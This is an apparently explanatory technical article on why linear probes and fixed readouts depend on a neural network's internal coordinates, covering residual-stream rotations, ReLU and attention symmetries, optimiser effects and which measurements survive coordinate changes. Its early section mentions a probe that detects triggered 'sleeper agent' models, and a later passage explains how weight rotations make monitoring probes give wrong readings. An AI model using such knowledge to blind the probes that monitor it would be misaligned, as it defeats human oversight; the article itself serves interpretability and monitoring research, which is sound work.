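# Coordinate dependence of linear readouts: why a probe that works on one neural network architecture may fail on another

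## Hidden states, linear probes and the choice of coordinates

A linear readout uses a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network to estimate something, such as whether a text is toxic or which word comes next. Researchers use linear readouts to study and monitor networks. The weights depend on the order and scale of the internal numbers, which are part of a coordinate system that the network's behaviour only partly determines. Two networks can hold the same information and give identical answers while their internal numbers differ throughout, so weights that work on one may produce noise on the other. Whether this happens depends on the architecture and on what a researcher means by using "the same" readout twice.

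### Hidden states and layers

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs a new one. The hidden state, written h, is the list, or vector, at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position corresponds to one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The width, written d, is the number of entries in h, and it is several thousand in current language models.

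Most of those models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a row of layers around one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back through another linear map. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update in a form equivalent to this:

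u = h₍ℓ₋₁₎ + Attention(h₍ℓ₋₁₎), then h₍ℓ₎ = u + MLP(u).

The hidden state after ℓ layers is the token's starting vector plus everything those layers have added. The output matrix, also called the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary.

### Probes and fixed readouts

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records h at one layer, and fits weights w and an offset c so that the score w·h + c predicts the label, leaving the network itself unchanged. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They fitted a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), at each layer they examined. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without reversal from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Deeper layers cannot contain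 more information about the picture than the picture itself, so the falling error shows that the information becomes easier to extract with a weighted sum. A linear probe measures only this ease of extraction. A good score does not prove that the network uses the property, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may ignore information that a probe can decode.

A common measure of probe performance is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the classifier ranks examples backwards. Barez and colleagues describe a detector tested on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a harmful policy. The detector used a single direction in the residual stream to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above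 0.99.

A fixed readout takes its weights from the model's own matrices or from the mathematics of the task, rather than fitting them to the model under study. The best-known case is the logit lens, which *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes as decoding intermediate hidden states with the unembedding matrix. Someone studying a network that adds numbers modulo a prime might instead project h onto the task basis, the coordinates in which the task is simplest. For modular addition, these are sines and cosines.

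### What the outputs leave open

Suppose that the next layer computes Wh. Take any invertible d × d matrix D, that is, any matrix that some other matrix D⁻¹ undoes, and make two replacements:

h′ = Dh and W′ = WD⁻¹.

If h′ = Dh and W′ = WD⁻¹, then W′h′ = WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, so all later values in the network are unchanged. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this as a proposition and tests it on two small image classifiers, inserting a matrix D after a hidden layer and its inverse into the final classifier. Predictions agreed on every test input, and the scores changed by about 0.00001, which is rounding error. No behavioural test can therefore establish which coordinates a network uses, because the altered and original networks give the same outputs for the same inputs.

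Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show that if two models of equal width d give every input the same scores, exactly one invertible matrix D maps the first model's final hidden states onto the second's. They assume that the hidden states span all d dimensions and that both output matrices have full rank. Because the second model's output matrix has full rank, a linear map can recover its hidden state from the scores. The scores are themselves a linear function of the first model's hidden state, so combining the two maps gives D. If the output layer also has offsets, D may come with a constant shift. The proof covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor expect that earlier layers may obey weaker or approximate versions of the rule.

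Physicists call this kind of freedom a gauge freedom. For example, adding ten volts to the electric potential everywhere changes no current or force, so the zero point of the potential is a convention. *Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) applies the term to the attention mechanism, where the output depends on two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_QᵀW_K. Rotating both matrices by the same R changes the product to W_QᵀRᵀRW_K, which equals the original because RᵀR is the identity, so the output stays the same. For hidden states, a gauge change is an invertible change of coordinates combined with a change to later weights that keeps the outputs the same.

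A measurement is gauge-dependent if a gauge change can alter its value, and gauge-free under a stated group of gauge changes if none of them alters its value. The group must be stated because a measurement can be gauge-free under one group and not under another. For example, rotations never change the length of h, but a stretch along one axis can. Armenta (2026) concludes in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that hidden activations are a property of a network together with a choice of parameterization, and that the many methods that treat them as a property of the network's function alone are mistaken.

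The identity needs a linear map on the receiving side, and an architecture that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately allows far fewer matrices D. The residual stream nearly meets this requirement. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a trained transformer with a slightly simplified normalisation step and applied one random rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The model's loss of about 3.02 nats changed by less than it varies between training runs from different random starts. However, they also report that in ordinary trained transformers a few coordinates of the stream carry values up to twenty times larger than the rest, which would almost never happen if the axes were chosen at random. They suspect the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales each weight's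 update separately. Training may therefore not pick a rotation at random, even though the outputs permit any of them.

### A quarter turn in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has a hidden state with two entries, h = (a, b), and a probe that predicts whether a is positive. With weights w = (1, 0), the probe outputs a, so its AUROC is 1.

We can build a second network by rotating the hidden space 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a), and rotating the later weights to match. If the next layer in the first network computes 3a + 2b with weights (3, 2), the corresponding layer in the second has weights (−2, 3) and computes (−2)(−b) + 3a, which is the same sum, so the two networks behave identically.

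The old probe still reads the first entry, which is now −b. If a and b are independent, −b carries no information about the sign of a, and the AUROC drops to 0.5. If a and b tend to rise together, the result is worse than chance because the probe ranks the examples backwards. Fitting a new probe on the same labelled examples gives the weights (0, 1), which read a from the second entry, and the AUROC returns to 1.

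The old probe makes fewer errors when the rotation is smaller. After a rotation by an angle θ, its output is a·cos θ − b·sin θ. If a and b are independent and have the same normal distribution with mean zero, the output has the same sign as a in a fraction 1 − θ/π of cases. This is 75% at 45 degrees, 50% at 90 degrees and 0% at 180 degrees.

In a wide network, a random rotation affects any probe roughly as the quarter turn does in two dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of the order of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. By the same formula, the old probe's accuracy would be within about half a percentage point of 50%. Real hidden states do not spread evenly in all directions, so the actual figure would differ. Such rotations may occur in practice. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained transformers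 compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially uniform random rotation, which a single fitted matrix can undo. The finding comes from one independent researcher and from models with at most 70 million parameters.

### Three meanings of using a probe on another model

Much confusion about gauge-dependence comes from a phrase, "we applied the probe to the other model", that covers three different procedures.

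A researcher can apply a probe to another model without refitting its weights. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a probe once, on 1,600 examples, to separate true statements from false ones. It then freezes the probe, uses it to score the hidden states of a series of altered models, and reports a measure of "probe drift". The identity threatens this procedure most directly, because w stays fixed while h becomes Dh. Altered copies of one model probably keep most of the original's coordinates, so the risk there may be modest, though equal outputs would not guarantee that they do. Between unrelated models the procedure may be undefined, because a probe needs one weight for each number in the hidden state. Among the models that Lee and Kondor study, Qwen-2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers in each hidden state and Mistral-7B has 4,096.

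A researcher can also refit the probe by running the same labelled texts through the new model, recording its hidden states and fitting new weights. Alain and Bengio fitted new weights in this way at each layer they probed. If h′ = Dh and D is invertible, then for any old weights w, the weights w′ = (D⁻¹)ᵀw give w′·h′ = w·h. Every probe on h therefore has exactly one counterpart on h′ that assigns the same score to every input, so an unrestricted linear probe can fit the labels equally well in either coordinate system. Refitting can find the best fit because, as Alain and Bengio note, fitting a linear classifier of this kind is a convex problem, without false optima. The common claim that linear probes are gauge-dependent thus applies to a particular vector of weights, not to the procedure that fits it. However, a penalty on large weights or a limit on the number of nonzero weights can make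 the refitted probe's performance depend on the coordinates.

The guarantee holds for two networks connected by some invertible D. Separately trained architectures need not be connected this way, so a refitted probe can fail on one of them for reasons unrelated to a linear change of coordinates. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset, and that evidence from one model does not carry over to another. Their survey includes an example from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it held the current player's piece or the opponent's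 reached 99%. The first probes did worse because of the property they were trained to predict, and no invertible D would have fixed that.

The remaining procedure is to apply a fixed readout, and whether a gauge change can spoil it depends on where its weights come from. Sines and cosines taken from the mathematics of modular addition stay the same when the hidden states change coordinates, so they can fail just as an old probe does. The model's own output matrix already includes the compensation W′ = WD⁻¹ at the final layer, so there it returns the model's actual scores in any coordinates. At an earlier layer, the output matrix is reliable only to the extent that the layer uses the final layer's coordinates.

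## How much freedom each architecture leaves

The operations the network applies to h next determine which matrices D count as gauge changes. A transformer contains linear maps, elementwise functions and normalisation steps, so this freedom varies within a single model, and it also varies between architectures.

### The linear head

The output matrix leaves the most freedom. By Lee and Kondor's theorem, if two equally wide networks produce the same scores, exactly one invertible matrix D maps the final hidden states of one network to those of the other, provided that the hidden states span all d dimensions and both output matrices have full rank.

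Let W and W* be the output matrices of the first and second networks. Because these matrices have full rank, there is a matrix D that maps the first network's hidden vector h(x) to the second network's hidden vector for the same input. Equal scores mean that W*Dh(x) = Wh(x) for every input x, and since the vectors h(x) span the whole space, W*D = W. If D sent a nonzero vector to zero, W would too, which is impossible because W has full rank, so D is invertible. D is also unique, because a matrix is determined by its values on a spanning set.

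Under these assumptions, the score vectors span a space with as many dimensions as the hidden state, so two networks of widths 3,584 and 4,096 cannot both meet the assumptions and give equal scores. If their scores are equal, at least 512 dimensions of the wider network's hidden space do not affect them, either because its hidden states have no component in those dimensions or because its output matrix maps those dimensions to zero.

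Real language models convert scores to probabilities with a softmax, which ignores any number added equally to all the scores. The same vector can therefore also be added to every row of the output matrix without changing the probabilities. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal scores force a nearly linear relation between the hidden states. The error depends on the output matrix. If the matrix maps some direction nearly to zero, the scores barely constrain the hidden state along that direction. These results apply only to the final layer, so two networks with equal outputs may compute quite different things in earlier layers.

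### Layers with an elementwise nonlinearity

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. The function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. W₂ can undo a change of coordinates only after ReLU has been applied, and most changes alter the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the vector by 45 degrees, applying ReLU, and rotating back gives (1, −1), because the rotated vector, (√2, 0), has no negative entry for ReLU to replace.

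Reordering the neurons leaves the network's output unchanged if the columns of W₂ are reordered to match. Multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number s and dividing its outgoing weights by s also preserves the output, because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z). Carmo Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to a trained ReLU network with 20 hidden neurons, and the average change in output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error. A negative s does not preserve the output, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). With smoother functions such as GELU, even positive rescaling changes the output, which generally leaves only reordering.

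Gated MLPs, which many recent language models use, restore some of this freedom. Each neuron's value is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear factor, so a researcher can double the linear factor and halve the outgoing weights without changing the gate or the network's output. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists both gated and ReLU networks as having a rescaling freedom.

An invertible matrix on 4,096 coordinates has about 16.8 million free entries, while 4,096 ReLU neurons allow only 4,096 scaling factors and a choice of order. A gauge change can still break a readout of a particular ReLU neuron, but the repair is simple because the same neuron still exists at another position and scale.

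### The residual stream

In most current transformers, every layer reads the residual stream through a normalisation step. One such step, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by its length, up to a constant, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale weight. Rotations preserve length, so the network can rotate before or after dividing and get the same result. Stretching a single coordinate changes the length by a factor that depends on the vector. For example, doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4), which raises the length from 5 to about 7.2, but it turns (4, 3) into (8, 3), which raises the length from 5 to about 8.5. RMSNorm would then divide the two vectors by different amounts, and no fixed matrix later in the network can undo a factor that varies between inputs. Stretching every coordinate equally is harmless because the division cancels it.

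Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning any rotation or reflection, can act on the stream of an RMSNorm transformer without changing its outputs. They call this computational invariance. The proof follows an input through the network:

- The token vectors become Q times their old values, so the stream starts as Qh, and RMSNorm passes the rotation on.
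- Every matrix W_in that reads from the stream becomes W_inQᵀ. This undoes the rotation, and the attention or MLP part computes exactly what it did before.
- Every matrix W_out that writes to the stream becomes QW_out, so the new contribution arrives in rotated coordinates and adds up correctly with the old.
- The output matrix W becomes WQᵀ, which returns the original scores.

The learned scale weights would break the second step, because each one scales a single axis. As *QuaRot* (2024) explains, multiplying them into the next weight matrix beforehand avoids this without changing the network's outputs.

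The same rotation Q must apply at every layer of the network. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, attributes this to the skip connections, which add each layer's output to its input. The sum is useful only if both vectors are in the same coordinates. Each layer could have its own rotation if every skip connection contained its own adjustable matrix, but standard transformers have no such matrix.

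Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates before it divides. That average is the hidden state's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which a general rotation moves. Van Nierop concludes that LayerNorm permits only the rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed, so they act on d − 1 dimensions instead of d. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768, this reduces the number of free angles from 294,528 to 293,761. Ashkboos and colleagues recover the lost angles by converting the model to an RMSNorm network with the same outputs. They fold the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the scale weights into those that read from it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same conversion. Even without a rotation, the conversion can change a probe's output because it deletes the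 stream's component along the all-ones direction. A LayerNorm model may carry any amount of this component, since every later layer discards it.

Engineers already use these rotations on working models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream onto its directions of greatest variation and delete the remaining directions, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks without worked examples. *QuaRot* rotates models to remove extreme values from the stream so that they can run at 4-bit precision. A monitoring probe trained before the rotation will give wrong readings afterward, even where the model's outputs hardly change. In these cases, whoever applied the rotation Q knows it and can correct the probe exactly by replacing its weights w with Qw.

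### Attention heads

An attention head compares positions using a query vector q and a key vector k, and only their product qᵀk affects the result. For any invertible matrix A, replacing q with Aq and k with (A⁻¹)ᵀk leaves this product unchanged. Rotating both vectors together is a special case. The head also computes a value vector for each position, mixes these vectors, and sends the mixture through a linear map back into the stream. The values can therefore be multiplied by any invertible matrix, as long as the linear map is adjusted to undo it.

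Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that for standard attention there is nothing beyond this except renumbering the heads. With n heads, the group of permitted changes in one layer is

(GL(d_k)ⁿ × GL(d_v)ⁿ) ⋊ S_n.

GL(d_k) is the group of invertible matrices that act on the d_k entries of a query or key, and the exponent n means that each head has its own matrix. GL(d_v) is the corresponding group for values. S_n contains all reorderings of the heads, and ⋊ means that a reordering also moves the matrices chosen for those heads. The proof assumes that the projection matrices have full column rank and that inputs can steer the heads' attention sufficiently, which Wang and Wang call head-wise attention controllability. On pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changes from this group preserved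 the outputs to machine precision, while changes from outside it caused large errors.

Many newer models, including LLaMA and Qwen, use rotary position embeddings, which remove most of the freedom in queries and keys but none of the freedom in values. The method groups the entries of q and k into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The attention score between tokens m positions apart becomes qᵀR(m)k, where R(m) applies these rotations. A now cancels only if applying it before or after R(m) gives the same result for every m. Because the pairs rotate at different rates, A cannot mix them and can only rotate and rescale within each pair. This is equivalent to multiplying each pair by a complex number, so Wang and Wang write the remaining group for one head as GL(1, ℂ) to the power d_k/2. With 64 entries per query,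 the free numbers drop from 4,096 to 64.

Wang and Wang's result, described as "complete" in its title, appears to be complete only for attention weights when the coordinates of the residual stream stay fixed. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model of 110 million parameters, while van Nierop counts 1,473,409 in the smallest GPT-2. The attention heads account for 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions (12 layers of 12 heads, with 64 entries per head), and the remaining 293,761 in van Nierop's figure are exactly the rotations of the residual stream under LayerNorm. Wang and Wang's group leaves out these rotations because it is a product of separate groups for each layer, and a rotation of the stream changes every layer at once. Their formula also omits the reordering of MLP neurons. Someone who reads the stream with a probe therefore also needs the result of Ashkboos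 and colleagues.

### How training settles on one coordinate system

All permitted coordinate systems give the same outputs, so the training data alone cannot determine which one the network learns. That also depends on the random starting weights, the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) and regularisation, which usually means a penalty on large weights.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyze this freedom for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input x to h = Ex and reconstructs it as Wh. If E and W are optimal, so are VE and WV⁻¹ for every invertible V. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each step changes EEᵀ and WᵀW by the same amount, so their difference EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value throughout training. That difference determines how much V stretches the hidden space.

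We can work this out by hand for a network with a single hidden number. Let e be the weight into it and w the weight out of it, and suppose training brings their product to 1. If e starts at 1 and w at 0, then e² − w² stays at 1, and training ends at e ≈ 1.27 and w ≈ 0.79. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Both networks reconstruct the input perfectly, but the hidden number is 1.62 times as large in the first. More data would not remove this difference. Weight decay, a penalty proportional to e² + w², would remove it, because for a given product this sum is smallest when the two weights have equal size.

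Shi and colleagues tested the theorem by training many autoencoders and checking whether the distances between inputs in the hidden space matched across pairs of runs. Without regularisation, at every finite sample size tested, 0 of 48 pairs matched, and 0 of 500 matched in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. Starting from very small weights also worked, as did tying the weights so that W = Eᵀ.

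However, even weight decay determines V only up to a rotation. It fixes VᵀV, and therefore all distances, but for any rotation R, replacing V with RV leaves both this product and the sum of squared weights unchanged. Similarly, in the one-number example, e and w can both switch sign. This freedom doesn't affect the distances that Shi and colleagues compare, but a probe trained on one network may still fail on another because their coordinates can differ by an arbitrary rotation.

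It is less clear how far the theorem applies to ordinary networks. Shi and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m and examined the coordinates just before a linear head. With weight decay and 250,000 images, distances agreed in 96 of 96 pairs of runs, as expected. But without weight decay, the sets of nearest neighbours also agreed in 96 of 96 pairs, although the researchers had predicted that this agreement would be unreliable. Small starting weights had less effect than predicted when the optimiser used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and so disturbs the conserved quantity. The mechanism seems real, but its strength depends on details of training that the theorem leaves out.

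Researchers can also choose the coordinates for ReLU layers. Carmo Terin adds a penalty that pushes each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights towards equal length, which removes the rescaling freedom. Validation error was 0.516 with a weak penalty and 0.517 without one, but rose to 0.63 when the penalty was ten times stronger.

### Adam and the favoured axes

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that, as a result, if two transformers differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and SGD trains both on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay equal at every step. Since normally distributed starting weights also have no preferred direction, SGD should be equally likely to produce any rotated version of the trained network, setting aside the per-coordinate scale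 weights of the normalisation.

With Adam, by contrast, the direction of training depends on the choice of axes. Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On the first step this reduces to the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of (1, 0.1) produces a step along (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Adam again steps along (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this step points along (1, 0).

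Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, measured the effect with pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The control pairs differed by a perturbation of about one part in ten million. After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs had diverged four orders of magnitude more than those of the control pairs. By the end of training, the products of the rotated pairs' query and key matrices, which no rotation can affect, differed by 56%. Rotated pairs trained with SGD, or with a version of Adam that uses one shared average for all weights, diverged only about as much as the control pairs. The starting coordinates therefore influence which solution a network learns under Adam, and undoing the rotation after training will not make the two copies match.

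Adam's dependence on the axes does not prove that it aligns anything with them. The first evidence of alignment came from Tim Dettmers, who reported unusually large coordinates in the residual streams of large transformers. Elhage and colleagues reproduced them in a model of 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. As a more general test, they used kurtosis, a measure of how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. If a network's features point in random directions, the entries of h should be approximately normally distributed, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher, and they fell to 3 when the activations were randomly rotated.

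Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the extreme values by elimination. The values remained when they used a normalisation step with no preferred axes. Next they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The stream now had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When every layer had a different rotation, the extreme values nearly vanished, and the model learned just as well. This was evidence that the optimiser was the cause, though they did not claim to have proved it.

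In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, until both reached the same loss. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution) passed 100 under Adam and stayed near 0 under SGD. They call the result conclusive, which is fair for this model, but they tested only one small model, trained on simple children's stories. SGD also needed about sixteen times as many steps, so repeating the test on a large model would take a lot of compute.

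The favoured axes of the stream may be a by-product of training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters trained significantly worse with Adam after a rotation that mixed all its parameters. Elhage and colleagues rotated only what passes between the stream and the layers, and performance did not drop. If both results hold generally, Adam benefits from axes somewhere in the network, but probably not from those of the stream.

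Favoured axes help less than one might expect when moving a probe between training runs. Singh notes that Adam treats all reorderings and sign flips of the axes alike, and so does the usual random initialization. A large feature may therefore settle on axis 17 in one run and on axis 902, with its sign reversed, in the next. Favoured axes are also compatible with the nearly random rotations that McCann measured between runs, if only a few coordinates are affected.

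### From one architecture to another

If a readout with fixed weights gives consistent results on twenty trained copies of one model, the copies may have started from the same weights, in which case the agreement is little evidence about the architecture. Or part of the architecture may tie meaning to particular coordinates. In a model with rotary embeddings, for example, the fastest-turning pair of key entries is the same pair in every copy, so a readout of how much that pair contributes to attention can work on all of them. In GPT-2, an invertible matrix may have mixed all 64 key entries, so success on the twenty copies would give no reason to expect the readout to work there.

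The optimiser's influence does not carry over reliably between architectures either. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating the parameters hardly affected Adam's performance on ResNet-50, an image classifier, but worsened it on transformers. Evidence about preferred axes in one of these architectures is therefore a poor guide to the other.

If two models differ in width, not even a square matrix D can relate their hidden states. The nearest substitute is a rectangular matrix O with perpendicular columns of length 1. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses such matrices to turn a transformer into a wider one with the same function, and a probe w on the narrow model becomes Ow on the wide one. This works because the wide model is built from the narrow one using a known O. Two architectures that different teams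 trained separately will not give equal scores on every input, so Lee and Kondor's theorem does not guarantee an exact map between them. Agreement among copies of the first architecture is no evidence about the coordinates of the second. A researcher can learn those only from the second model's weights and hidden states.

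## Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

One can check whether a measurement depends on the coordinates by replacing every hidden state h with h′ = Dh, rerunning the whole procedure, including any fitting, and comparing the two results.

The relevant matrices D form a few standard groups. Orthogonal matrices, which are rotations and reflections, preserve all lengths and angles. A uniform scaling multiplies every coordinate by the same positive number, while a coordinate rescaling gives each coordinate its own nonzero factor. Permutations reorder the coordinates. A translation adds one fixed vector to every hidden state, and an affine map combines an invertible matrix with a translation. Kornblith et al. (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that any invertible matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix, a coordinate rescaling and another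 orthogonal matrix. A measurement that survives both rotations and coordinate rescalings therefore survives every invertible matrix.

In the table below, δ is the difference between two class means, Σ is a covariance matrix, D⁻ᵀ means (D⁻¹)ᵀ, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that does not apply to the readout's offset. A readout survives if refitting it in the new coordinates leaves its ranking of all inputs, and therefore its AUROC, unchanged.

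| Measurement | Effect of h′ = Dh | Changes that leave the result the same |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted linear probe | Weights D⁻ᵀw give the old scores | Every invertible affine map |
| Ridge probe (penalty on squared weights) | The old scores now cost λ‖D⁻ᵀw‖² | Orthogonal maps, translations |
| Probe with at most k nonzero weights, including a single neuron | The old scores may need more than k weights | Permutations, coordinate rescalings, translations |
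| Probe with a penalty on absolute weights (L1) | The old scores now cost λ times the sum of absolute entries of D⁻ᵀw | Permutations, sign flips, translations |
| Difference of class means | Score δᵀh becomes δᵀDᵀDh | Orthogonal maps, uniform scaling, translations |
| Covariance-corrected difference (linear discriminant) | D cancels in δᵀΣ⁻¹h | Every invertible affine map |
| Principal components | Σ becomes DΣDᵀ | Orthogonal maps, translations; uniform scaling keeps each component's share of the variance |
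| Cosine similarity | Inner product uᵀv becomes uᵀDᵀDv | Orthogonal maps, uniform scaling |
| CCA between two networks | Correlations stay the same | Every invertible affine map, separately for each network |
| Linear CKA between two networks | Inner products between inputs change through DᵀD | Orthogonal maps, uniform scaling, translations, separately for each network |
| Matrix of Euclidean distances | ‖u − v‖² becomes (u − v)ᵀDᵀD(u − v) | Orthogonal maps, translations |

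Many common measurements survive rotations but few other changes of coordinates, because DᵀD equals the identity exactly when D is orthogonal. Surviving rotations is enough for work inside the residual stream of one RMSNorm transformer, where the only allowed changes are orthogonal maps and uniform scaling. Non-uniform stretches matter at the input to the output matrix, in attention values, in ReLU layers, and in any comparison between separately trained networks.

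### Fitted probes

The unrestricted probe's predictions are unaffected by every invertible map only if the labels determine a single best fit. With no more examples than coordinates, many weight vectors can fit the labels perfectly, and the training algorithm determines which one the probe learns. Kornblith and colleagues note that in this case, and also when training stops early, the solution depends on the scale of the inputs. Rotations still don't affect the predictions. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that if a logistic probe starts from zero weights and follows gradient flow, rotating all the inputs rotates its entire training path. This is because the loss depends on the data only through inner products w·h, which don't change when w and h rotate together. Stopping training early therefore makes a probe behave like a ridge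 probe, even if a paper describes it as unrestricted.

With a ridge penalty, doubling a coordinate halves the weight needed to produce the same score. This cuts the penalty on that weight to a quarter, so the fit relies more on that coordinate. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) states the general rule that a learning algorithm with a squared penalty is unchanged by every orthogonal map, while one with a penalty on absolute values is unchanged only by some, such as permutations.

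Many probes that researchers simply call linear are ridge probes, because scikit-learn's logistic regression adds a squared penalty by default. Lee and Kondor use the default penalty strength. In one experiment, they took 29 coordinates derived from the hidden states of Pythia-70m, a small language model, applied 20 random affine changes of coordinates, and retrained the probe after each. Its mean AUROC was 0.969, with a standard deviation of only 0.0008 across coordinate systems. With 4,096 coordinates and a few hundred labels, the penalty influences the fit much more, so I would not expect the variation to stay this small.

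### Stretching one coordinate

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates with independent, normally distributed noise. The first has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The second has class means of +0.1 and −0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1, so it carries little information about the class.

The difference of class means is δ = (2, 0.2), which gives the score 2h₁ + 0.2h₂. In the positive class, the score has mean 2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 2.02 and variance 2² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 1 = 0.08, so its standard deviation is about 0.28. The mean is about seven standard deviations above the threshold at zero, so the accuracy is practically 100%.

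Multiplying the second coordinate by ten and dividing the later weights applied to it by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The second coordinate now has class means of +1 and −1 and noise of standard deviation 10, so δ′ = (2, 2) and the score is 2h₁ + 2h₂′. The score averages 2 + 2 = 4 in the positive class, but its variance is 2² × 0.01 + 2² × 100 = 400.04, which gives a standard deviation of about 20. The average is therefore 0.2 standard deviations from the threshold, so the accuracy is about 58%.

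In the old coordinates, the new score is 2h₁ + 20h₂. Stretching the noisy coordinate tenfold has raised its weight a hundredfold, because the stretch multiplies both the coordinate and the difference between its class means by ten.

The linear discriminant corrects for this by multiplying δ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. With independent noise, that means dividing each entry by its variance:

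- Before the stretch, the weights are (2/0.01, 0.2/1) = (200, 0.2), and the score is 200h₁ + 0.2h₂.
- After the stretch, they are (2/0.01, 2/100) = (200, 0.02), and the score is 200h₁ + 0.02h₂′. Since h₂′ = 10h₂, this is 200h₁ + 0.2h₂ again.

The cancellation holds for any invertible D, since (Dδ)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹Dh = δᵀΣ⁻¹h, provided the covariance matrix Σ is also invertible. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity, but the cancellation is then guaranteed only when D is a rotation.

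A ridge probe falls between the two readouts. If it predicts labels of +1 and −1 by least squares, it has the direction of the linear discriminant when the penalty λ is zero and approaches the difference of means when λ is very large. With λ = 100, the probe is almost perfectly accurate in the original coordinates but only 62% accurate in the stretched coordinates. Lowering λ to 1 in the stretched coordinates gives almost perfect accuracy.

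Single-neuron probes have the opposite weakness. The stretch does not affect them, because each coordinate keeps the same ratio of signal to noise. But rotating the original coordinates by 45 degrees mixes the clean signal with the noisy one in both new coordinates, and the accuracy of the best single neuron drops from almost 100% to 86%.

### Principal components, and how many to keep

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Rotating the data rotates these directions with it and doesn't change their variances, but stretching the data can produce directions that don't correspond to the original ones. In the two-coordinate example, the leading component is initially h₁ + h₂, up to a constant, and classifies 86% of inputs correctly. After the stretch, the leading component consists almost entirely of the noisy coordinate and classifies 54%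 correctly.

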